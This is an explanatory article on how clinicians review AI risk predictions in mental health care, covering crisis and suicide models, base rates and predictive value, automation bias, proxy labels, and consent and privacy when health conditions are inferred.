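# Human Review of AI Predictions in Clinical and Mental Health Care

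## How a clinical prediction reaches a human reviewer

A clinical prediction model uses statistics or machine learning to estimate a patient's chance of having a condition now or a health event later. Well-known examples are the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures. Researchers produce thousands of these models a year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the current reporting guideline for such work. It cites at least 731 modelling studies on covid-19 in the first twelve months of the pandemic.

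Hospitals and mental health services use AI models to estimate a patient's risk of death, sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), a suicide attempt or a psychiatric crisis. A clinician usually looks at the estimate before anyone acts on it. In human-in-the-loop review, a person sees a model's output before it affects care and can accept, change or reject it. An override is the reviewer's decision to depart from the output, whether or not that decision is right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's job from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It warns that this arrangement assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

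### From the record to the clinic

*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates the chance that a patient will enter a crisis within the next 28 days. The researchers built it from 5.8 million record entries on 17,122 patients of the mental health trust that serves Birmingham and Solihull in England. They define a crisis as an urgent need for services such as emergency assessment or hospital admission, after at least a week without such a need.

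The record holds dated entries for contacts, referrals, diagnoses, risk assessments and admissions. Software groups these by week and turns them into features, the numbers a model takes as input, such as the count of past crisis episodes or the number of weeks since the last missed appointment. The final model uses 104 features, all drawn from entries dated before the week of the prediction.

If developers test a model on data that include entries made after the cut-off date, such as a discharge code, the model will do better in the test than it can in the clinic. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information visible at the moment of the query. The paper separately discusses frequent observation, unplanned tests and consultations, which may be recorded before the cut-off and improve prediction, but often reflect a clinician's existing suspicion.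 In Birmingham, unplanned contacts had the biggest short-term effect on the score. A high score shown to a nurse may therefore partly reflect a colleague's or the patient's own concern from the week before.

Every week, the model computes a score between 0 and 1 from the features. The model is a long sequence of decision trees, each improving on the ones before it, and has no simple equation that a clinician could work through by hand.

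Hospitals commonly set a threshold for a model's score, and a score above it triggers an alert or a particular treatment. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be based on medical reasoning about the harm of each kind of mistake, not on which cut-off maximises some statistic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Using a 10% threshold for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Clinicians from different countries favoured thresholds from 5% (up to 19 false positives per true positive) to 40% (up to three for every two). Two well-run hospitals could therefore choose different thresholds for the same model and give their reviewers very different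 amounts of work.

The Birmingham teams worked from a ranked list instead. Every two weeks during a six-month trial, each of four community teams received the names of the 25 patients on its caseload with the highest scores. The fixed length keeps the workload steady, but the score needed to make the list varies with the caseload. Clinicians, most of them nurses, saw each name on a dashboard with the score and key clinical information. They then filled in a form with their own assessment of the risk, whether they agreed with the model, and whether they planned to telephone, visit, or take no new step because the team was already managing the risk.

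### What the accuracy figures mean

The Birmingham model has a published sensitivity of 58%, meaning it flags 58% of true cases, and a specificity of 85%, meaning it leaves 85% of non-cases unflagged. The published base rate, the share of the population that has the condition or will have the event, is 4.0%.

Among 10,000 patients, then, 400 will have a crisis. The model flags 232 of them (58%) and misses 168. Of the 9,600 who will not have a crisis, it leaves 8,160 alone and falsely flags 1,440 (15%). A reviewer who works through all 1,672 flags will find that about 14% are right. That last figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition or event:

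positive predictive value = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags) = 232 ÷ 1,672 ≈ 14%

If the event is ten times rarer and the model exactly as good, the result is much worse.

| Among 10,000 patients | Base rate 4% | Base rate 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Will have the event | 400 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 232 | 23 |
| Missed | 168 | 17 |
| Falsely flagged | 1,440 | 1,494 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 1.5% |

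The number of false flags barely changes, because nearly everyone was already a non-case, but the number of true flags falls to a tenth. The reviewer now sees one real case in about 65 flags. To get back to one in seven with the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 98.6%. A hospital that chooses a model on sensitivity and specificity alone cannot tell how many of its alerts will be false.

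The 4% base rate is a share of patient-weeks, so the 10,000 "patients" are actually 10,000 weekly scores, all from people with at least two earlier crises on record. A service that applied the model to all its patients would probably have a lower base rate. Even within the Birmingham data, the rate ranged from 1.9% for organic disorders such as dementia to 7.2% for personality disorders. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 7% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one.

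Two further measures describe the scores before anyone sets a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Birmingham model's AUROC was 0.797, so in about 80 of 100 such pairs the patient who went on to have a crisis had the higher score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's AUROC unchanged but put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUROC value is enough to label a model useful.

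Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk across a group. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event. In the worked example, the 10,000 scores should add up to about 400. If every score were divided by 100, they would add up to about four, but the AUROC would still be 0.797 because the patients would be in the same order. Garriga and colleagues calibrated their scores with a method that moves them towards the observed frequencies and preserves their order. A reviewer who sees only a ranked list needs the order to be right, but a clinician who reads "20% risk" and uses it to decide whether to make a home visit needs the number to be right.

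### Diagnosis, forecast and treatment recommendation

A reviewer's options depend on the type of output. Collins and colleagues divide prediction models into diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, and prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. Some newer systems also recommend or issue a treatment.

A diagnosis describes a patient's current condition. When ADNEX gives a tumour a 30% chance of malignancy, the tumour is already either malignant or benign, so a surgeon who doubts the estimate can look for independent evidence before operating. Psychiatry has fewer tests that could provide such evidence, but a clinician can at least interview the patient again or ask a colleague to do so.

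A reviewer can check a treatment recommendation in a different way, by judging whether the drug suits the patient. Utah is running pilots of AI treatment recommendations. In one, an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including depression. A physician reviewing a renewal can compare it with the existing prescription and the patient's present state. It is harder to judge whether the patient will do better on the drug than off it, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

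A forecast is the hardest kind of prediction to check because the outcome is still unknown when the reviewer sees it. No scan or interview can establish whether a crisis will begin within the next 28 days. The reviewer can confirm that the inputs are correct and make a second forecast, but that forecast may not be accurate enough to test the first. In a 2014 study, *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, clinicians' assessments using an 18-point checklist had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.59 for high-risk events over 30 to 180 days, while a model that used the medical record reached 0.73 to 0.79. This is one older comparison, and it is little evidence of what clinicians add when they see a model's score. Still, a clinician's disagreement with a forecast is, by itself, weak evidence that the forecast is wrong.

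A single patient's outcome is very weak evidence of whether a prediction was sound. Of every 100 patients whom the Birmingham model flags, about 86 will have no crisis even if it performs exactly as published. A larger problem is that clinicians act on predictions, which can change the outcomes. If visits and telephone calls prevented half of the 232 crises the model had correctly flagged, a later audit would find 116 crises among 1,672 flags. The model would look worse because it had been useful, with an apparent positive predictive value of 7% and sensitivity of 41%. Garriga and colleagues could not observe the crises that clinicians believed they had prevented. To do so, clinicians would have had to ignore the predictions, which the researchers considered ethically and legally unacceptable.

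The distortion can also run the other way, when a self-fulfilling prediction changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a centre that wants to reduce palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The centre decides to treat only those patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds it from the patients it would have helped. These patients now die even sooner, which widens the survival gap between the groups, and the model's AUROC stays stable or even improves.

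The error in that example is to treat a forecast of survival as a forecast of benefit. Tying a threshold to an action makes this error easy, because it turns a prognosis into a treatment recommendation that nobody has tested as one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified setting with two groups of patients and a treatment that previously went to everyone or to no one. If a model in that setting is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has changed nothing and is useless for decisions. Stable accuracy alone is therefore a poor sign of success, and falling accuracy may be a good or bad sign depending on who received treatment before.

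### Which cases a person sees

Services can place human review at different points. One option is for a person to review every case before anything takes effect. Utah's pilots begin this way. Physicians check the first 250 of Doctronic's patients in real time, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In a newer pilot, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne treatments, and physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go to a pharmacy, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported in October 2026. In the worked example, reviewing every case would take 10,000 reviews to find 400 crises.

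Reviewing only the flagged cases cuts the work to 1,672 reviews. This is the natural pattern for alerts and ranked lists. The reviewer can dismiss a false flag but never sees the 168 patients the model missed, so any safeguard for them has to come from ordinary care.

In later review, reviewers check cases after the output has taken effect, often by drawing a sample. Both Utah pilots move to later review, for the next 1,000 patients at Doctronic and roughly the next 500 at Nolla. It cannot prevent a mistaken prescription, though it may catch one in time to correct it. Its main use is to measure how often the system errs. To measure this for a crisis model, the sample must include unflagged patients. A random sample of 500 from the 10,000 would contain about eight missed crises, enough to show that the model misses some but too few to estimate the rate precisely.

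Later reviewers also know, or can find out, the patient's outcome. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) measured how misleading this knowledge can be, using AI models that made a series of decisions on hospital cases. When the models had the complete record, 90.9% of their intermediate decisions already named the documented final diagnosis, but only 41.9% were defensible on the information available at that point. When the models received the record step by step, 87.4% named the final diagnosis and 69.7% were defensible. An auditor who graded by the final diagnosis would have preferred the less defensible set. Auditors should therefore see the record as it stood when the prediction was made.

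### Automation bias

Human review at any stage can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students in a simulated flight task worked either without an aid or with one they knew was fallible, and those with the aid also knew that their gauges were always accurate. They still overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid missed, against 0.18 among students without an aid, and obeyed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Across all 100 events, they did somewhat better than the unaided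 group, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Professional training does not reliably prevent these errors. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine on a false fire message, although the organisers had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Experiments with clinicians have since found the same tendency in medicine. With a crisis model, a clinician may make a commission error on any of the 1,440 false flags, or an omission error with any of the 168 patients the model missed if they take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

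## Deciding whether the data can support a mental health prediction

A team must first decide whether its data can support predicting a mental health condition. The training records have to correctly identify who has the condition, and the information about a new patient has to be relevant to it. Failures here are hard to detect later because the usual accuracy figures compare a model's output with the recorded labels. If those labels are wrong, a model can score well and still be wrong about the patients.

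The Birmingham developers avoided part of this difficulty by predicting an urgent need for services, which the trust routinely records. Researchers trying to detect depression or suicide risk rarely have such a definite outcome.

### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded sign, such as a diagnosis code or a forum post, that developers use in training as a stand-in for the condition. Most research on detecting mental illness from social media relies on proxy labels. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles published from 2021 onwards. In 104 of them (76.5%), the label came from a hashtag, a keyword, membership of a topic community or a user's self-description on the platform. Another 19 combined automated labelling with human checks. Seven used questionnaires, and only six used clinical or administrative records.

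The labels in a dataset may not reliably show who has a condition. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling of a widely used collection of Reddit posts, built for eRisk, a series of competitions in detecting health risks from online text. The original version covered 892 users. The 137 "depressed" users had each stated that they had a diagnosis of depression; writing "I think I have depression" was not enough. The 755 "controls" were random users, plus some people who posted in the depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis. Someone with severe, untreated depression who wrote in that forum every night could therefore count as healthy. A model trained on these labels learns, at least in part, to recognise people who talk about having a diagnosis. Even a model that scored 100% against these labels would repeat every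 labelling error.

He and colleagues therefore read strong results in this field as evidence that a model can separate two proxy groups on one platform, not that it can diagnose anyone. They consider the models easier to defend for tracking trends in a population. That is reasonable if the errors stay roughly constant over time, since a rise in posts labelled as distressed may then reflect a real change even if many individual labels are wrong. Constant errors don't help a clinician reviewing one person's prediction, because that prediction may be one of the wrong ones.

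Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions. In 137 of them (68.2%), the researchers identified the condition by a method of their own or did not explain how they had done it. Only 17 studies specified that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. Nearly three quarters of the studies concerned depressive disorders, but some researchers equated depression with negative mood, others equated it with suicide risk, and some did not distinguish self-diagnosis from a clinician's diagnosis. Bleuze and colleagues found no rigorous validation of any of these systems in a realistic clinical setting. Most of the studies used language models that are now several generations old, but a newer model trained or tested on the same labels would have the same labeling problem.

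### What private messages can reveal

Even with a sound label, the information about a new person may not be relevant to the condition. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested this with unusually rich data in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviour donated a total of about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and completed eight questionnaires about their experiences over the past month. The researchers removed identifying details and ran ten openly available language models inside a secure system. Each model received material from the 30 days the questionnaires covered and predicted the adolescent's answers.

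The researchers compared several ways of selecting messages. In the most successful, a model described how an experience might come up in ordinary chat, and software then searched for messages of that kind. For trouble sleeping, the software might look for someone saying they were still awake at a certain hour. The table gives the results for this method, averaged over the ten models. Closeness is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's length. Correlation measures how strongly higher predicted scores go with higher reported scores, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

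| What the questionnaire measured | Closeness to reported score | Predicted in the right quarter of the scale | Correlation with reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative experiences with peers | 91.6% | 90.4% | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 61.0% | 0.31 |
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | 51.4% | −0.14 |
| Belonging | 76.1% | 30.6% | 0.05 |
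| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | 35.8% | −0.23 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 73.9% | 29.5% | 0.05 |
| Social support | 69.4% | 26.1% | −0.22 |

The models had some success predicting the first three measures, which concern things that happen in messages, such as an insult, a block or a conversation about suicidal thoughts. Even there the relationship was weak, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people. For the other five measures, the predictions did not help identify who had higher scores.

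The closeness figures do not show this failure. Suppose five people report scores of 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model predicts 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8. The model has ranked the five people in reverse order, but its average error is 0.4 points, a tenth of the scale's 4-point range, so its closeness is 90%.

Predictions can be close in this way whenever most people's scores are similar and the model predicts scores near the middle. For comparing oneself with others, closeness was 83.3%, but the predicted scores varied less than half as much as the reported ones, and the correlation between them was −0.14. With about 80 participants, a correlation that small could easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the predictions carried no useful information about who compared themselves more. A service choosing whom to contact would gain nothing from them.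 One simple check is whether a model does better than giving everyone the group's average score.

### Why visible support is weak evidence of feeling supported

Ding and colleagues also analysed 204 reasoning traces, the working that these models write out before they answer, half from predictions with lower errors and half from predictions with higher errors. In one trace about social support, the model listed friends' supportive replies, listening and practical help as direct evidence, and reasoned that direct evidence called for a high answer. It predicted 3.8, but the participant had reported 0.

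The messages showed that friends had offered support, but not that the adolescent had found it available or adequate. A person may receive many supportive messages because they are in great distress. This may be why a more targeted search did not help. Closeness on this measure was 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for a search using the questionnaire's own wording. A model made a similar mistake with belonging when it took affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of close relationships and gave the maximum score of 7 to someone who had reported 2.

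The mismatch may also have arisen because the models missed some of the support that the questionnaire covered. Ding and colleagues describe the questionnaire as covering supportive interactions received on social media, including help and listening, but the models were given only Instagram messages, without the content of photos, videos or audio.

Models also confused the participant with other people. One model pooled references to suicidal thoughts with the participant's replies to friends' disclosures, then predicted a score of 3.5 for communication about mental health. The participant had reported 0. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) found the same confusion when their software analyzed Reddit posts. It matched "they get really violent" to the symptom of agitation, although the writer worked at a clinic and was describing children there. Their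 method looks for passages in which users describe their own state. In one test, it raised the share of selected posts that annotators had marked as symptom evidence from about 10% to 17%, so about five in six selected posts were still unmarked.

Missing evidence also caused errors. In the Instagram study, a model found no message linking social media to anxiety or withdrawal and gave a score of 0 for problematic internet use, although the participant had reported 3.33. Manduru and Domeniconi argue that a system should leave a question unanswered when evidence is missing, so that a clinician can follow it up. Their own system does this only in part. It leaves an item blank if it finds no relevant passage, but enters 0 if it finds one and rejects it as being about somebody else, even though the user's own state is unknown in both cases.

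Despite these results, messages may still contain some trace of felt support. The researchers prompted existing models and did not train them on questionnaire answers. A model trained on thousands of paired archives and questionnaires might find statistical signs that are not obvious in any single message, much as hospital risk models do. Its developers would have to show that it could distinguish people who felt more supported from those who felt less, and predictions close to people's actual scores would not be enough to show this. Ding and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which software points out supportive exchanges and asks the person how they experienced them. Self-reports have faults, including poor recall, but a person's own judgement is part of what a questionnaire about felt support measures.

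### When a hospital's own records disagree

Clinical records are usually a better source than social media because a professional has seen the patient, but the outcome in a record is still a proxy. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz et al., 2026) describes a project at GGzE, a mental health institution in the southern Netherlands. The project aimed to predict suicide incidents among inpatients within one month, using the records of 5,044 patients from the end of 2015 to August 2021.

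GGzE defines a suicide incident as a suicide or a non-fatal attempt with some intention to die, and includes self-harm or risky behaviour that could have been fatal. Clinicians must distinguish these from self-harm with another motive, such as relieving emotional pain. The protocol required staff to enter every incident in a digital reporting system. The medical director's office also kept a register, but its total was different. The office explained that it reviewed the reports and recorded only the severe incidents.

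The developers chose to count all incidents. This gave the model more examples to learn from but also added more cases in which the patient's intention was unclear. Clinical experts thought even the larger total was too low. They suspected staff were not reporting less severe incidents, perhaps because they did not follow the protocol, found the subject sensitive or were unsure what the patient intended.

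Incidents missing from the records distort both training and testing. The model learns to treat a patient whose incident wasn't recorded as a non-case. In testing, correctly flagging a similar patient may count as a false alarm if that patient's incident is missing too. If some wards report more fully than others, the model may also learn which wards those are.

The developers searched clinicians' daily notes for the missing incidents. The software found many passages about suicidality but could not pick out actual incidents. It had trouble with negated phrases such as "not feeling suicidal", indirect wording such as "jumping off a bridge", and a standard template that asked whether the patient had expressed suicidality that day. Reading the notes by hand took three days for a small dataset, which was too long to repeat whenever the model needed retraining. A current language model would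 probably handle the negations better, but it still could not recover an incident that nobody had written down or determine what a patient had intended.

The inputs had similar gaps. The record did not describe a patient's social network, so the developers estimated it from the number and type of contacts listed. They estimated the quality of the therapeutic relationship from the number of primary practitioners a patient had during the stay. They recognised that these figures might not reflect what they were meant to measure.

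Clinicians expected the most from GGzE's suicide prevention questionnaire, but only 21.95% of cases had a recent one, even though the protocol required it at least once a year. Clinicians suspected that colleagues often completed it only when they were already worried, so a completed questionnaire, like the unplanned contacts in Birmingham, may partly have reflected existing concern. The questionnaire was also missing more often for patients under 18, although their incident rate was similar to older patients'.

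The developers judged the model successful against an accuracy target of 70% to 90%. If accuracy means the share of patients classified correctly, that target is too easy to meet for a rare event, because a model that flags nobody is more than 90% accurate when fewer than one patient in ten has an incident.

GGzE has not yet used the model in care and plans a small pilot. The project exposed the gaps in the records, and the developers asked for a suicide-incident checkbox in the institution's new record system. The project also raised the question of what the model was for. One proposal would have given the time-consuming questionnaire only to patients the model flagged. The clinical experts, including the medical director, refused to let an unfinished model replace an established assessment. They agreed instead to have the system prompt clinicians to complete a questionnaire if the tone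 of a patient's notes worsened and no recent questionnaire was on file. A false alarm would then take up some staff time, but no patient would lose an assessment.

### The dispute over predicting suicide

Researchers disagree about whether to try to predict suicide in individual patients, even with good records. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, quote one critic who argues that sorting individual psychiatric inpatients by risk "has no role to play" in preventing their suicides.

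Critics mainly argue that because suicide is rare, most of the people a model flags will not die by suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Positive predictive values ranged from 6% to 17%. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, so at the lower end a model misses more than half of the people it is meant to find. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than older risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or prioritizing treatment. They recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm receive a needs assessment, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare that has been shown to work.

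Rarity is a strong objection to predicting suicide deaths, but a much weaker one to predicting repeat self-harm among people who have recently been in hospital for it. Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a hypothetical model would perform if it flagged cases at ten times the rate of non-cases. For suicide within a year in the general population, 0.1% of its flags would be right. After hospital treatment for self-harm, the figure would be 17% for suicide and 66% for repeat self-harm.

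#### What clinical guidance recommends

The main English guidance is *Self-harm* (2022), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). It advises clinicians not to use risk tools, scales, or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who should receive treatment or be discharged. Assessment should focus on the person's needs and safety, as the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains. NICE expects professionals to take the guideline fully into account, but following it is not mandatory.

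In 2025 NHS England issued *Staying safe from suicide*, which extended this advice to all mental health practitioners in England. According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, the guidance describes a "low-risk paradox", in which 80% of people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been judged low risk at their last contact. This is good evidence that a low rating should not reassure anyone. The figure alone can't show whether the ratings are informative, because that also depends on how many patients receive each one. If clinicians rated 95% of all patients as low risk, the remaining 5% would account for 20% of the deaths, and their death rate would be almost five times that of the low-risk group.

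Supporters of the guidance sometimes overstate the case. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asks organisations to comply with NICE, gives the tools' positive predictive value as below 5% and concludes that they are "wrong over 95% of the time". That error rate applies only to the patients a tool flags. The tool is usually right about the much larger number it doesn't flag, though mainly because suicide is rare.

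Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) report in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that the 2016 Australian and New Zealand guideline agrees with NICE. The 2024 guideline of the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, by contrast, treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care. It also states that the effect of prediction models on suicide and self-harm rates still needs evaluation.

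Seyedsalehi and Fazel also challenge the basis of NICE's advice. The committee wanted evidence on whether risk tools improve patient outcomes, but NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies. Both compared how well different professionals predicted repeat self-harm, so neither tested the effect of using a tool. The committee relied mainly on its members' own expertise and saw no need to recommend further research. Seyedsalehi and Fazel consider it legitimate to fear that services will use scores to deny care, but they point out that nobody has tested whether services deny care more often with tools than without them. Fazel helped to develop several of the risk models at issue and declares this as a competing interest. The criticism of the evidence review stands regardless, but it does not show that the tools improve outcomes.

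#### When a low predictive value may be acceptable

Defenders of prediction mostly accept that few flags will be right, but argue that this may not matter if the response is cheap and harmless. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of how accurate a model would have to be to justify its cost in US primary care. If each flagged patient received safety planning and telephone calls, the model would be cost-effective at a positive predictive value of 0.8% for suicide attempts, or one correct flag in 125. For deaths, the required value was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the required values were 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths. All these thresholds assume a specificity of 95%.

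The 6% to 17% that Spittal and colleagues consider too low is well above all these thresholds, so the two sides can accept the same accuracy figures and still disagree about whether a model is worth using. However, the thresholds come from economic modelling and hold only if the calls and safety plans prevent as many attempts as the analysis assumes. Researchers have only recently begun trials to test whether acting on suicide predictions helps patients.

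Researchers agree more about harmful responses. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* rules out relying on such models for coercive measures like involuntary psychiatric holds, because so many of the people affected would be false positives. The developers of OxSATS, a tool that estimates suicide risk after self-harm, similarly write in *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare* that a raised score should not have harmful consequences or simply determine whether a patient is admitted.

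The defenders still face two difficulties. First, a response that seems harmless may not be. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* notes that welfare checks by police can do harm, and that the danger may differ between groups of patients. Second, extra help is usually scarce. If a team has time for 25 additional calls, a ranked list also determines who does not get one. A service can describe its model as a way to offer more care and still be using it to allocate care, which NICE advises against.

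The critics have to say what services should do instead. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* sets out two common objections, that flags expose many patients to needless intrusion and that unflagged patients may be denied treatment they need. It then raises the question of whether clinicians' own evaluations are any more accurate. In the 2014 comparison, clinicians' evaluations using a checklist were less accurate than a model based on medical records. Clinicians who have more patients than appointments must set priorities, and if scores are banned, they must rely on judgement alone. The critics' best answer is to offer effective care to everyone in a defined group, such as all patients treated in hospital for self-harm. This avoids the need for prediction if the service can afford it.

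Most existing models for predicting self-harm and suicide are not ready for use. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that more than 90% had not been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from outside the data used to develop them. They reject blanket criticism of the field and identify a handful of models that perform well. A service considering one of those would still need to test it on its own patients.

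### Questions to answer before building a model

A service should be able to answer the following questions in writing before it commissions a model. Several draw on the checks that Ding and colleagues propose for researchers.

1. What is the outcome, and who decides that it has happened? Two clinicians can classify the same sample of records independently. If they often disagree about what counts as a suicide attempt, the definition needs work before any modelling starts.

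2. Which true cases does the label miss? Comparing it with another source, such as emergency department records or death registrations, gives a rough count. The service should break the count down by age, ethnicity and ward, because a shortfall concentrated in one group will make the model underestimate that group's risk.

3. Could the outcome appear in the data at all? An insult can appear in a message and an overdose in a hospital record. The data must also preserve who did what, to whom and when.

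4. Does the outcome depend on how the patient experienced an event, or on what the patient believes caused it? If so, the service should plan to ask the patient and use the data only to decide what to ask about.

5. What will the system do when it has too little information? It needs a way to return "not known", and someone must be responsible for following up those patients.

6. Does the model distinguish between patients better than something simpler? Suitable comparisons include the number of previous episodes and the judgement of the clinicians who already know the patients.

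7. What will staff do after a flag, and what would that do to someone flagged by mistake? The answer sets the lowest positive predictive value the service can accept. If staff would respond with detention or a refusal of treatment, no current suicide model is accurate enough.

8. Could the service offer the same help to everyone in the group? If a follow-up call is cheap enough to make to every patient leaving hospital after self-harm, the service can make the calls without a model.

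## Consent, privacy and harm when health conditions are inferred

Inferred health data is information about a person's health that they did not disclose but someone derived from other data. A patient who tells a doctor about panic attacks has chosen to disclose them and knows what the doctor knows. If software infers panic disorder from her messages, sleep data or missed appointments, she may not know about the inference or have recognised the condition herself. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress using Social Media* (2018), which estimated stress from Facebook and Twitter activity, points out that few users realise how much health information their digital traces can yield.

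Consent to share data may not cover the health conditions later inferred from it. Someone who agrees to share step counts has not obviously agreed to a depression score, and at the time nobody may have known that step counts could be used to predict depression. The problem is smaller inside a hospital, where patients expect the treating team to use their records to anticipate what might go wrong. It grows when the prediction is shared outside that team, with another agency, a company or a relative.

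An inference is also hard to contest. If a doctor misreports what a patient said, the patient can correct the record. If a model estimates her risk of a crisis at 30%, she can correct a wrong input, but she can't show that the estimate was wrong, even if no crisis follows. In psychiatry, her objection may even count against her. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues, 2026) lists denial of symptoms among the reasons the disorder is hard to diagnose, so a person who rejects that label could seem to confirm it.

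### The right not to know

The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, entitles people to know any information collected about their health. It also requires others to respect a wish not to be told, though national law may make exceptions in the patient's interest. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, have not joined it.

Much of the debate about the right not to know concerns genetic tests for conditions such as Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder that no treatment can yet stop. Some people with an affected parent prefer not to take the test, because they could not forget the result and could do little about it. Critics of the right reply that people need information to make their own choices, and that ignorance can harm others, such as a future child. The right is therefore strongest when knowing would not help,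 and weakest when an effective treatment depends on early detection. Most psychiatric predictions fall between these cases. They are also much less certain than a Huntington's test, so a patient may be distressed by the prediction of an illness that never develops.

Before it runs the model, a service has to ask patients whether they want to hear the result. If staff ask only the patients with high scores, those patients can infer from the question that their score was high.

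Models that predict many diseases at once make it harder to ask patients for consent. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a research model that estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases from past diagnoses, age, sex and a few facts such as smoking. The researchers trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study, and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. If a clinic used such a model for a patient worried about diabetes, the same calculation could also return estimates for dementia, pancreatic cancer and depression. Because nobody can give considered consent to a thousand separate predictions, a clinic could instead calculate only the risks it has a reason to act on, or let patients choose between broad groups of conditions, such as those grouped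 by whether early treatment can improve them.

### Harms of correct predictions

A correct prediction can do harm if the wrong person learns of it. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) lists workplace discrimination, social isolation and blackmail among the consequences when someone identifies a patient in leaked mental health data, and adds that exposure can worsen the illness.

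A trained model can leak private information, just as patient records can. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's data were in its training set. If every patient in that set had schizophrenia, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Unusual records are the most vulnerable, and Mandal and colleagues note that small mental health datasets contain a high proportion of such records.

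Other organisations may want a prediction for their own reasons. The 2018 stress study names insurance companies. An employer could use a prediction of depression to reject an applicant, a school could treat a pupil as a future problem, and police could visit someone who had not asked for help. More accurate predictions make this worse because insurers gain more from them.

Even a well-meant alert can reach the wrong person. *Psychologists are mining social media posts for mental health research* (Reynolds, 2020) describes Radar, a service launched in 2014 by the Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity. People could sign up for emails that told them when someone else's tweets contained phrases suggesting distress, but the people who wrote the tweets had not signed up. Critics objected that a bully or stalker could use the service to learn when a target was most vulnerable, and the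 charity suspended it within two weeks. *Social Media Suicide Watch* raises the same danger with the case of Conrad Roy, who died by suicide in 2014 after his girlfriend urged him to. A system that alerted the person closest to him might have alerted her.

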